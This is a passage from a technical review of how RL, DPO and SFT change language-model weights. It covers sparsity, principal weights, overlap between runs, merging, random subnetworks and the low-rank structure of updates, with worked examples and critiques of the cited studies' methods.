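Within a single matrix, the visible changes form stripes. For each of their five RL models, Zhu and colleagues marked every weight in layer 13 whose bf16 value had changed. They then computed each weight's consensus ratio, the share of the five runs that changed it. A map of these ratios has horizontal stripes in the query, key and value matrices and vertical stripes in the output projection. They saw similar stripes in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B.

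A row stripe means that RL changed many of the weights that compute one particular number. If $x$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, then the $i$-th number in the query is

$$q_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j,$$

which uses only row $i$ of the query matrix. The score for how well a query matches a key is $\sum_i q_i k_i$. Changing row $i$ of the query matrix therefore changes one term of this sum, for every token the model reads. In the value matrix, a row stripe changes one of the numbers that attention passes from one position to another.

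The output projection takes in the numbers $z_j$ that the attention heads produce. (A head is one of several units in a layer that perform attention in parallel.) The projection's output is

$$\sum_j z_j \times (\text{column } j),$$

so a column stripe changes how the model uses one of these numbers.

The rows of the query, key and value matrices and the columns of the output projection correspond to the internal channels of attention heads. The visible changes are therefore denser in some channels than in others. Zhu and colleagues found these differences both between heads and within a single head. The pattern was much weaker across the columns of the query matrix and the rows of the output projection.

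### Principal weights and small weights

Zhu and colleagues also asked whether RL avoids the weights that matter most to the structure of a matrix. They approximated the starting matrix $W_0$ by keeping only the $k$ largest components of its SVD, which gives $W_0^{(k)}$. The principal weights are the fraction $\alpha$ of positions where $W_0^{(k)}$ has the largest absolute values, and the principal mask $M_{\text{princ}}$ marks these positions.

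A principal weight need not be a large weight. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 4.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -1.6 \\ -1.6 & 3.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the first piece has singular value 5 and the second has 4. With $k = 1$, only the first piece counts. The two weights of 0.4 then score 2, while the weight of 4.2 scores only 1. The small weights rank higher because the second piece almost cancels them in the full matrix.

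Disturbing these positions sharply reduces a model's reasoning performance, according to *Lift the Veil for the Truth* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), as cited by Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues use these positions as a stand-in for directions in which a small change has a large effect, and their theory predicts that RL should avoid such directions.

If $M$ is the set of weights that RL visibly changed, the overlap is

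$$\text{Overlap}(M_{\text{princ}}, M) = \frac{|M_{\text{princ}} \cap M|}{|M|},$$

the share of changed weights that are principal. If the changes fell at random, the overlap would be about $\alpha$. With half of all positions in the mask, for example, half of the changed weights would be principal by chance.

Across the layers, the changed weights overlapped with the principal weights less than expected by chance. They overlapped more than expected by chance with the weights closest to zero in $W_0$. The changes also fell outside the principal weights in models trained for web research, software engineering and other tasks that require many actions, and in models trained with DPO and SimPO.

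Zhu and colleagues say that SFT, by contrast, targets principal weights. The overlap ratio can't show this when SFT has changed nearly every weight. If 97% of the weights have changed and half of all positions are principal, the ratio must lie between 48% and 52%, regardless of where SFT made its largest changes.

### How much of this comes from rounding?

Rounding alone could produce the same result for RL. If training moved every weight in a matrix by 0.00003, then in bf16 all weights smaller than about 0.0077 would show a change, and none larger than about 0.0154 would. The changed weights would overlap with the small weights far more than expected by chance. Principal weights tend to be larger than average, despite exceptions like the 0.4 above, so the overlap with them would fall below chance even though the update was the same size at every position.

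Zhu and colleagues recognise that changes show up more easily in small weights, and they repeated the comparison after removing those weights from the principal mask. The overlap fell further. They read this as stronger evidence that RL avoids principal weights, since most of the remaining overlap had come from weights that were both principal and small. But the weights left in the mask are larger, and rounding is most likely to hide updates to large weights, so the same drop would be expected from rounding. A more informative test would compare principal and non-principal weights of the same size, or measure the changes in the fp32 master copy.

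The same problem affects the stripes. If one row of the query matrix has smaller weights than its neighbours, more of its bf16 values will change even when all the rows move equally far. To show that the pattern comes from the structure of the pretrained model, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training. They rotated the value and output matrices in both layers and also shuffled the attention heads in one. These operations change the weights without changing what the layer computes. After RL, the positions of the changed weights matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance in the altered layers, but still matched well in the untouched layers.

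The experiment shows that the positions of the changes depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged. It doesn't rule out rounding as the cause, because rotating a matrix or shuffling its heads also changes which positions hold small weights. Zhu and colleagues have established where changes appear in the stored bf16 model, but it is still unknown whether RL actually moves principal weights less than other weights of similar size.

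Rounding should be less of a problem when measuring the direction of the whole update instead of counting individual weights. Ruscio and Thompson compared updates with the main directions of the activations, the lists of numbers that each matrix receives as input. They found that during alignment training, the stage after pretraining, updates to the query and key matrices were concentrated in these directions. Updates to the output matrices were close to random relative to the directions that most affect the model's predictions.

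This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, even though both papers use the word "principal". Zhu and colleagues use it for positions in the weight matrix, and Ruscio and Thompson for directions in the data that flows through it. The second pattern follows partly from how gradients work. For a single token, the gradient of a matrix is

$$\nabla_W = \delta\, x^\top,$$

where $x$ is the input and $\delta$ is the error signal from later in the network. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of $x$, so updates lean towards the directions that are most common in the inputs, whatever the training goal. Ruscio and Thompson found the same pattern in late pretraining and under every training objective they applied to one checkpoint, so it is not specific to RL.

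## Does RL need particular weights, and do separate runs make the same change?

Two RL runs that start from the same model tend to change many of the same weights. To measure this, Mukherjee and colleagues took the set of weights that each run changed, $A$ for one run and $B$ for the other, and computed how much of each set lies in the other:

$$o_1 = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad o_2 = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}.$$

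Suppose a model has ten weights. One run changes four of them, another changes five, and three weights are in both sets. Then $o_1$ is 75% and $o_2$ is 60%. Some overlap would occur by chance. If the second run had picked its five weights at random, it would have included half of the first run's four on average, so the chance level for $o_1$ is 50%. By the same reasoning, it is 40% for $o_2$.

Zhu and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of weights in both sets by the number in at least one of them. In the example this is 3/6, or 0.5. If two runs change random shares $p$ and $q$ of the weights, the expected Jaccard overlap is about

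$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq},$$

which comes to 0.29 for shares of 0.4 and 0.5.

### Overlap between runs

The overlaps that Mukherjee and colleagues found are well above chance. The table gives the chance levels in brackets.

| What differed between the runs | Unchanged weights in each run | $o_1$ (chance) | $o_2$ (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 63.3% and 63.3% | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
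| Training data | 63.3% and 85.4% | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 87.1% and 77.0% | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The first two rows compare DPO runs that started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. The last row compares a DPO run with Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, which started from the same SFT model as that run. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME is the only model in the table that learned from answers it generated during training.

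Zhu and colleagues compared the same five RL models in which they had mapped the stripes. In layer 13, the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of models was 0.58 for the query matrix, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. Across the layer's seven matrices, the average ranged from 0.55 to 0.60, and the chance level from 0.37 to 0.47.

These overlaps look closer to chance mainly because the runs changed more than half of the weights, which leaves less room above the chance level. A Jaccard overlap of 0.58 between sets of equal size means that each run changed about 73% of the weights the other did, compared with 60% expected by chance. That is about 33% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, similar to the 38% for the two DPO runs with different seeds.

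Zhu and colleagues describe the five models' training data as disjoint, but they list the same mixed data source for two of them, NV-ProRL and NV-ProRL-v2, so the five models are not entirely separate cases.

Rounding could also produce some of the agreement, because changes to small weights show up more easily in every run. Suppose half of a model's weights are small and each has a 60% chance of showing a change, while the other half are large and each has a 10% chance. Each run then changes 35% of the weights. Even if the runs have nothing else in common, $o_1$ and $o_2$ will be about 53%, above the supposed chance level of 35%. Neither team adjusted its chance level for weight size, so it is unclear how much of the overlap would remain after that adjustment.

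### Same positions, different directions

Two runs can change the same weights and still make different changes. Suppose both runs change the same four weights, one by (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and the other by (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01). The Jaccard overlap is 1, the highest possible. To compare the directions, we can use the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) = \frac{\sum_i \Delta_{A,i}\,\Delta_{B,i}}{\|\Delta_A\|\,\|\Delta_B\|},$$

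which is 1 for changes in the same direction, −1 for opposite changes and 0 for changes at right angles, also called orthogonal. Here the four products cancel and the cosine is 0.

Wu and colleagues computed this cosine layer by layer for two pairs of RL models, one pair with 1.5 billion weights per model and the other with 7 billion. The changes were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer. In the 7B pair, one run changed 14.3% of the weights and the other changed 23.3%, with 11.5% of all weights changed in both. The second run therefore changed about 81% of the weights that the first did, compared with 23% expected by chance. But the two changes had opposite signs in 49% of the weights that both runs changed, which is about what chance would give.

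Other pairs don't fit this pattern. DeepScaleR, trained on mathematics, and DeepCoder, trained on programming, changed 18.45% of the weights in common. The changes had opposite signs in only 1.92% of all weights, so the two models moved in the same direction at about 90% of the shared positions. DeepScaleR and another mathematics model, E1-Math, had opposite signs in 0.56% of all weights, compared with about 2.7% if positions and signs were random. This agreement could arise if one model was trained from the other or if they shared a stage of training, so it is worth checking how these models were made. Wu and colleagues list the same starting model for all of them.

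A cosine near zero also doesn't prove that two runs learned different things. Suppose each change is the sum of a useful part that both runs share and a larger part specific to the run, such as noise from the sampled answers. If the shared part has 30% of the total length and the run-specific parts are unrelated to it and to each other, the cosine is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Two random directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix typically have a cosine of about 0.0002 in size, so even a cosine of 0.01, which would look like zero on a plot, would be far above chance.

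Wu and colleagues write that SFT models, by contrast, converge along shared directions. They report no cosine similarities for pairs of SFT models, so their evidence for the contrast comes from merging the models.

### Merging RL models

Merging combines several finetuned models into one without further training. The simplest method, linear merging, averages their weights, which keeps half of each change:

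$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \tfrac12 \Delta W_A + \tfrac12 \Delta W_B.$$

Wu and colleagues merged RL and SFT models and tested them on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition problems). The table shows four of their linear merges.

| Models merged | GSM8K, separately | GSM8K, merged | MATH, separately | MATH, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL 7B: Qwen-2.5-7B-MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | 87.3%, 90.8% | 82.4% | 72.5%, 80.1% | 63.0% |
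| SFT 7B: Aryabhata and Satori-SFT | 86.8%, 86.2% | 94.2% | 71.5%, 45.5% | 71.9% |
| RL 1.5B: DeepScaleR and RLinf-math | 58.6%, 67.2% | 55.6% | 52.8%, 67.5% | 47.3% |
| SFT 1.5B: lul-SFT and MiniMath | 60.1%, 76.6% | 70.1% | 40.8%, 57.2% | 45.3% |

The RL merges scored below both of their parents. The 7B SFT merge beat both of its parents on GSM8K, but on MATH it beat the better one by only 0.4 points. Its MATH score was 13 points above its parents' average, mainly because one parent scored so poorly. The 1.5B SFT merge scored below its parents' average on MATH, and three other merging methods did worse still.

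There are exceptions on the RL side too. Task arithmetic, which adds the weight differences with a chosen scaling factor, merged RLinf-math and E1-Math into a model that scored 71.9% on GSM8K, higher than either parent. Two linear merges of different 1.5B pairs have identical scores on both benchmarks, to two decimal places, which needs checking.

Orthogonality alone does not explain the losses. If the effects of small weight changes simply added up, a linear merge would keep about half of each parent's improvement. Instead, the 7B RL merge did worse than the starting model, which scored 86.0% on GSM8K and 71.5% on MATH. Either the two changes interfere or something went wrong in the merging.

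Rounding is one possible explanation. Many RL changes are a single bf16 step, and bf16 can't represent half a step. If the merged weights were in bf16, a change that only one parent made would be rounded either to its full size or to zero.

The evidence on whether conflicting signs harm merging is mixed. Where two changes have opposite signs, Wu and colleagues' merging method keeps the one from the model whose outputs are more sensitive to that weight. The merged 7B RL pair scored 70.8% on MATH with this method and 63.5% without the sensitivity step. But DeepScaleR and DeepCoder merged badly despite having very few conflicts. Their linear merge solved 15.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, while the separate models solved 32.9% and 36.6%.

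These comparisons use few models, all from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The six mathematics RL merges reuse three models of each size, and there is only one SFT pair per size. The SFT and RL models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL.

### Retraining only the weights that changed

Overlap between runs would matter more if RL needed the weights that it usually changes. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether those weights are enough. They finetuned a model with all its weights trainable and recorded which ones changed. Then they repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for the weights that had not changed. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME.

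With DPO, average accuracy over five tests was 40.3% in the full run and 41.9% in the restricted run. With PRIME, accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500 was 69.8% in the full run and 72.2% in the restricted run. The second difference is 12 problems, about the size of the sampling error, so it is safer to treat the results as equal.

The weights of the two models also agreed closely, with 94.0% the same for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME at a tolerance of 0.00001. Most of this agreement is automatic, because the weights outside the subnetwork stay at their starting values in one run and hardly move in the other. In the public models made with the same two methods, 81.4% and 77.0% of the weights had not changed at this tolerance. If the new runs were similar, about 68% of the retrained weights matched for DPO and 59% for PRIME. That is still substantial, but a second full run with the same settings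 would show how much of the agreement comes from training only the subnetwork and how much from repeating the same data.

Mukherjee and colleagues also report that all the weights in the two models matched at a tolerance of 0.0001, and take this as evidence that training the subnetwork alone reproduces the full model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar figure, over 99.9%. Judging these figures requires knowing what share of weights already match between the starting model and the final one at the same tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues list this share only for tolerances up to 0.00001, but the share at 0.0001 can be estimated.

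The medians that Miahi and Belilovsky measured suggest a root-mean-square weight of about 0.02. RL and DPO move the weights by around a thousandth of their norm, which makes the root-mean-square change about 0.00002. If a share $f$ of the weights moved by more than 0.0001, then the mean squared change would be at least $f \times 0.0001^2$, and so

$$f \le \left(\frac{0.00002}{0.0001}\right)^2 = 4\%.$$

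At least 96% of the weights would therefore count as identical before any training. With such a wide tolerance, a match close to 100% is weak evidence that the restricted run reached the same solution.

This experiment shows that the changed weights are sufficient, but it can't show that they are necessary because it doesn't compare them with other sets of weights of the same size.

### Choosing the weights in advance

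Zhu and colleagues made such a comparison. They chose which weights to train by looking only at the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and then trained it with RL on mathematics. One set contained the principal weights, and others favoured non-principal or small weights. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Trainable weights | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
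|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst results and changed the model's outputs most slowly, as measured by KL divergence from the starting model. Training only the small or non-principal weights followed full training most closely. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RL works best on the weights their theory identifies.

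The random set is the most useful comparison because it is the same size as the set of small or non-principal weights. It trailed that set by 0.9 points after 320 steps and 1.5 points after 500. Almost all of the 1.5-point gap comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The random set was slightly ahead on AMC 2023 and tied on MATH-500. With one reported result for each set, differences this small could be due to chance.

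Rounding may also slow training on the principal weights. These tend to be large, and a large weight must change more before its rounded value changes in the bf16 copy that generates the answers. If so, a higher learning rate might close much of the gap.

### Random subnetworks

A stronger test is to train only a very small random subset of the weights. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov did this in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) with three Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They picked a random 1% of the weights in every matrix, kept the rest fixed, and trained with GRPO for 100 to 150 steps on mathematics or on sorting names alphabetically. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork (the "winning ticket") that can match the full network when trained alone.

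Training was restricted to a random 1% of the weights in 20 separate trials, and nearly all matched or beat full training. Any two of the random sets had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.005, the value expected for independent draws of that size. Performance stayed close to that of full training down to about 0.05% of the weights, dropped sharply at 0.01%, and collapsed below that. At 1%, training a random set also worked better than training only weights in the first layer or only weights in the last, so spreading the trainable weights through the network may help.

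The sparse runs needed much higher learning rates: 0.0001 for 1% of the weights, against 0.000001 for full training. Adewuyi and colleagues call this a puzzle, but Adam's step size suggests an explanation. If $S$ is the set of trainable weights, $g_i$ is the gradient of weight $i$ and each weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$, then a small step that follows the gradient improves the training objective by approximately

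$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} |g_i|.$$

A random 1% of the weights contributes about 1% of this sum, so $\eta$ must be 100 times larger to make the same progress. For 0.1% of the weights, it must be 1,000 times larger, which is again the rate they used.

The sparse runs therefore don't make a smaller change overall. If 1% of the weights each move 100 times as far, the norm of the total change is $100 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 10$ times as large. By the same reasoning, training 0.01% of the weights would need a learning rate of 0.01, about the size of a typical weight. Steps that large could be why training broke down at around this level.

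Adewuyi and colleagues explain their results differently. RL keeps each step small in terms of KL divergence, which for a small weight change $\Delta$ is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, \Delta^\top F \Delta.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a change in the weights along each direction. If only $r$ directions have much effect, and each is spread over many weights, then changing a random set of somewhat more than $r$ weights can have nearly the same effect as any update to all the weights.

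An estimate from 150 saved gradients of a 0.5B model puts $r$ at about 44. But this model's performance dropped sharply when it still had about 49,000 trainable weights, about a thousand times $r$. The theory could explain why training random sets of weights works, but it doesn't predict how small those sets can be before performance drops.

Training collapsed more often with random sets of weights than with full finetuning. The tasks were short and simple, and Adewuyi and colleagues expect that harder ones may need more trainable weights. They also suggest, but did not test, that training random sets may make models forget more of their earlier skills.

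Even so, the result is strong evidence that RL doesn't need one special subnetwork. If ordinary RL leaves about 70% of the stored weights unchanged, then about 70% of the weights in a random set are ones RL would not normally change, and training still works. RL may tend to change certain weights, since the changes in separate runs overlap more than uniform chance predicts, but in small models it can evidently learn with others. The most direct test would be to train only the weights that a full run left unchanged, with the learning rate tuned for that set. If the model still learned as well as in the full run, that would show that RL doesn't need the weights it usually changes.

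## Is the total change low-rank?

Two teams studied the weight difference $\Delta W$ and reached seemingly opposite answers. Mukherjee and colleagues computed the rank of $\Delta W$ for each matrix in four models. On average, it was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, including 99.4% for a GRPO model and 99.5% for the PRIME model. They concluded that the changes span almost every direction a matrix can represent. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) replaced each matrix's $\Delta W$ with one rank-1 component. The resulting models kept an average of 99.17% of the reasoning performance of full RL training.

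Both results can be correct, because rank counts every independent direction of change, however small, and two models can have similar accuracy even when their weights differ.

### Keeping one piece of each matrix

Cai and colleagues begin with the SVD of the difference,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the column and row patterns of each piece. They discard everything except the first piece and enlarge it until it is as big as the whole difference was:

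$$\Delta \hat W = s\,\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top, \qquad s = \frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top\|}.$$

They then add $\Delta \hat W$ to the starting weights and test the resulting model. They call the norm in this formula "L2", which must mean the Frobenius norm, because the other common meaning, the largest singular value, is the same for both matrices and would make $s$ equal to 1.

The RL models have 7 to 32 billion weights and come from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families. The five training algorithms were PPO, GRPO and three close relatives (RLOO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO). The paper's totals are eight models and seven training methods in the abstract, but 13 models and ten methods in the introduction. The benchmarks were AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH-500, Minerva and GSM8K for mathematics, and GPQA for science.

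The table shows how much of the fully trained model's MATH-500 performance remained when different shares of the pieces were kept. Distillation here means SFT on a stronger model's answers. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes its own answers and learns from the stronger model's token probabilities.

| Pieces kept in each matrix | Distillation | SFT | On-policy distillation | DPO | RL (DAPO) |
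|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest one | 1.5% | 2.5% | 56.4% | 62.3% | 100% |
| Largest 1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 100% |
| Largest 50% | 3.5% | 12.3% | 80.3% | 88.3% | 100% |
| Largest 90% | 23.3% | 46.8% | 89.3% | 93.3% | 100% |

Keeping only one rank-1 piece of the change to each matrix was enough for RL, but far from enough for SFT and distillation. The RL result also held outside mathematics. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, trained by playing a simple form of poker against itself, won 65% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its rank-1 version won 62%.

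The figure of over 99% in the abstract is the rank-1 model's accuracy divided by the RL-trained model's accuracy. The abstract calls it the share of the performance gains recovered, which would be a lower number. Suppose RL raises accuracy from 60% to 80% and the rank-1 model scores 79%. The ratio is 98.8%, but the rank-1 model has recovered 95% of the gain. Even the model before RL would have a ratio of 75%.

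### Full rank with one dominant direction

Adding a very small change to a rank-1 matrix can give it full rank:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum has rank 2, the maximum possible, but its singular values are about 2.005 and 0.005, so for most purposes it can still be treated as rank 1.

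An effective rank takes the sizes of the singular values into account. One common version is the stable rank,

$$\text{srank}(A) = \frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

which is 1 for a rank-1 matrix and $n$ for a matrix with $n$ equal singular values. For the sum above it is barely more than 1. Another version turns the singular values into shares $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ and computes $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.11 by the first definition and 1.75 by the second, so only figures computed in the same way are comparable.

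In a large matrix, many small singular values can together contribute more to the norm than the largest one. Suppose $\Delta W$ is the sum of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices: a rank-1 matrix with singular value 1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00125 in every entry. The largest singular value of the noise is only about 0.16, but the noise is spread over thousands of directions, so its Frobenius norm is about 5.1. The norm of the rank-1 matrix is therefore only 19% of the norm of $\Delta W$, and the stable rank of $\Delta W$ is about 27.

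The ordinary rank of this matrix is 4,096. For fp32 matrices of this size, PyTorch's default rank function ignores singular values below about 0.0005 times the largest, so it would return a rank of roughly 4,080, or 99.6% of the maximum.

The measured values are similar. In Cai and colleagues' DAPO model, the largest piece has 19.3% of the norm of $\Delta W$ on average, and the ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues found are all above 99% of the maximum. Some of the noise may come from rounding the weights to bf16 rather than from training. Rounding adds small errors throughout a matrix, so an update of exactly rank 1 would probably look close to full rank in a saved checkpoint.

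Real updates have more structure than one direction plus noise. In the DAPO model, the largest 1% of pieces account for 36.5% of the norm, compared with about 27% in the example.

Rank counts can be unreliable because they depend on the threshold below which a singular value is treated as zero. In *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026), training appeared to raise the rank of one of OLMo 2's key matrices by 1,439 at fp32 precision, because that many tiny singular values had crossed the software's threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, no matrix's rank changed by more than 87.

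They also computed the stable rank of $\Delta W$, averaged over the attention and MLP matrices, for dozens of public checkpoints. The table shows eight of the ten model families for which they measured both SFT and the stage after it.

| Model | Stable rank of the SFT change | Next stage | Stable rank of that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.4 | GRPO | 18.3 |
| Eurus-2 7B | 59.5 | PRIME | 10.8 |
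| Llama 3 8B (OpenRLHF) | 63.7 | PPO | 19.6 |
| Klear-Reasoner 8B | 277.5 | GPPO (a GRPO variant) | 89.4 |
| MiMo 7B | 382.1 | RL | 69.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 200.4 | DPO and RL | 25.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | 19.7 | DPO | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (RLHFlow) | 10.7 | DPO | 24.0 |

In eight of the ten families, the weight change made after SFT had a lower stable rank than the change made during SFT. The exceptions are the last two rows, where the stage after SFT was DPO. RL differences tend to have an effective rank in the tens, out of a possible thousand or more, so they are low-rank in this sense but not close to rank 1. This agrees with Cai and colleagues' result that the largest piece has 19.3% of the norm, which corresponds to a stable rank of about $1/0.193^2 \approx 27$.

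### What the rescaling does

The largest piece has only 19.3% of the update's norm and under 4% of its squared norm. Rescaling it to the full norm multiplies it by about 5.2, so the 99% result describes a model moved about five times as far in that direction as RL moved it. When Cai and colleagues varied the size of the piece, accuracy rose quickly and peaked at around 0.7 of the full norm, which is still about 3.6 times the piece's original size.

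The rank-1 model also has quite different weights from the model it imitates. The cosine similarity between $\Delta W$ and its largest piece is $\sigma_1/\|\Delta W\|$, or about 0.19. For two changes of equal length $\|\Delta W\|$ with a cosine of 0.19, the distance between them is

$$\|\Delta W\|\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.19} \approx 1.27\,\|\Delta W\|.$$

The distance between the starting model and the RL model is $\|\Delta W\|$. The rank-1 model is therefore about 27% further from the RL model than the starting model is, even though the rank-1 and RL models have nearly the same accuracy.

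Cai and colleagues also tested pieces other than the largest, one at a time, and found that several of the next largest improved reasoning substantially too. In another experiment, they gave the starting model the first 20 tokens of the rank-1 model's answer and let it continue. The starting model then performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. If much of the gain depends on how an answer begins, many different weight changes could produce that gain.

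The contrast with SFT is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. The SFT change had an average norm of 10.75, about a thousand times the DAPO change's 0.01. Rescaling then enlarged the SFT change's largest piece about 13 times. If the 2.5% is a ratio of accuracies, the rescaled SFT model did far worse than its starting point, because the same base model scored 62% on MATH-500 after only 5% of a DAPO run. The oversized change probably broke the model, in which case the result doesn't show how many directions SFT needs. A fairer comparison would find the best scaling for each method.

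Rescaling can't explain the last row, though. The largest 90% of pieces have almost all of the norm and need almost no enlargement, yet the SFT model lost more than half of its performance when the smallest 10% were dropped. This surprising result needs to be replicated.

### Do the weights keep their singular values?

The rank of $\Delta W$ doesn't determine what happens to the singular values of the weights themselves. For example, swapping the rows of a two-row matrix can be a large change, but it leaves all the singular values the same.

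Zhu and colleagues compared the singular values before and after training with a normalized shift,

$$\frac{\|\sigma(W_1) - \sigma(W_0)\|}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|},$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the ordered list of singular values. They also measured the angles between the leading singular directions before and after. Their main cases were the SFT and RL stages of Klear-Reasoner-8B, a long RL run on a 1.5B model, and the two UniReason models. RL left the singular values almost identical and barely rotated the leading directions, while SFT changed both much more. They found the same stability in models that RL had trained as agents and in models trained with DPO and SimPO. They concluded that RL preserves the structure of the pretrained weights and SFT distorts it.

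Qi and colleagues disagree about SFT. They measured the cosine similarity between the singular values before and after each SFT or RL stage, in 12 series of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The average was at least 0.9999 for every stage.

Part of the disagreement comes from the metrics. If training changes a matrix's singular values from 3 and 1 to 3.3 and 1.1, the normalized shift is 10%, but the cosine is exactly 1 because the proportions are the same. In Klear-Reasoner-8B, which is in both studies, the SFT stage moved at least one singular value in a typical matrix by 8.6% of the largest one, yet the cosine was 0.99993, so the proportions were mostly preserved. Qi and colleagues note that large changes of this kind look like a nearly uniform rescaling.

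The size of the update matters even more. A standard theorem, which Zhu and colleagues use in their theory, states that

$$\|\sigma(W_1) - \sigma(W_0)\| \le \|\Delta W\|_F.$$

Dividing both sides by the norm of $W_0$ shows that the normalized shift cannot exceed the relative displacement. If RL moves a matrix by 0.1% of its norm, the normalized shift in its singular values is at most 0.1%, whatever the direction of the update. The singular values therefore barely change under RL because the update is small, and their stability is not evidence that RL avoids the important directions.

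A better comparison accounts for how far the weights moved. The last column below shows the largest shift of any singular value in a matrix, as a percentage of the matrix's largest singular value, averaged over matrices.

| Model | Stage | Relative displacement | Largest singular-value shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | SFT | 0.030 | 0.24% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 0.002 | 0.02% |
| MiMo 7B | SFT | 0.189 | 1.60% |
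| MiMo 7B | RL | 0.003 | 0.03% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | SFT | 0.248 | 5.05% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | DPO and RL | 0.002 | 0.02% |
| Klear-Reasoner 8B | SFT | 0.290 | 8.63% |
| Klear-Reasoner 8B | GPPO | 0.002 | 0.02% |

For DeepSeekMath, SFT moved the weights 15 times as far as RL and shifted the singular values about 12 times as much. The two ratios are also similar for MiMo. For Klear-Reasoner, SFT moved the weights about 145 times as far as RL but shifted the singular values more than 400 times as much. The singular-value ratio is also the larger of the two for Olmo 3, but the gap is smaller. Heavy SFT can therefore change the singular values more than the size of its weight change would suggest, but this isn't a general difference between SFT and RL.

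### Splitting the change into three parts

Qi and colleagues then asked which part of $\Delta W$ improves the model. They write the difference in terms of the singular directions of the starting matrix $W_0 = U_0 \Sigma_0 V_0^\top$:

$$P = U_0^\top\, \Delta W\, V_0.$$

The diagonal entries of $P$ strengthen or weaken the existing pieces of $W_0$, which changes the singular values. The off-diagonal entries connect the input pattern of one piece to the output pattern of another, which the paper calls rotation. If the matrix isn't square, a third part of $\Delta W$, which the paper calls routing, can lie outside these directions. The three parts are orthogonal, so their squared norms add up to the squared norm of $\Delta W$.

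For the 2 by 2 example in the first section, where $W_0$ had singular values 3 and 1 and $\Delta W$ had 0.03 and 0.04 on its diagonal,

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.035 & -0.005 \\ -0.005 & 0.035 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Training raised the singular values to about 3.035 and 1.035. The diagonal accounts for 98% of the squared norm and rotation for the other 2%. There is no routing because the matrix is square.

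In real updates, by contrast, the diagonal had at most 0.1% of the squared norm in 14 of 17 RL and DPO stages. Removing it usually made little difference to accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the gains rarely depend on changes to the singular values. Such a small share is close to inevitable for RL, because only 4,096 of the nearly 17 million entries in a large square $P$ are on the diagonal. Even a random update would have about 0.02% of its squared norm there.

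Two SFT models with large diagonals give a more useful test. In Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, removing the diagonal lowered average accuracy by 4.3 points, and removing a random component of the same size lowered it by 15.2. But in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, removing the diagonal lowered accuracy by 20.3 points, and removing the random component lowered it by only 5.0. Without its diagonal, the second model repeatedly reversed itself, often never reached an answer, and used the word "wait" 172 times per response instead of 46.

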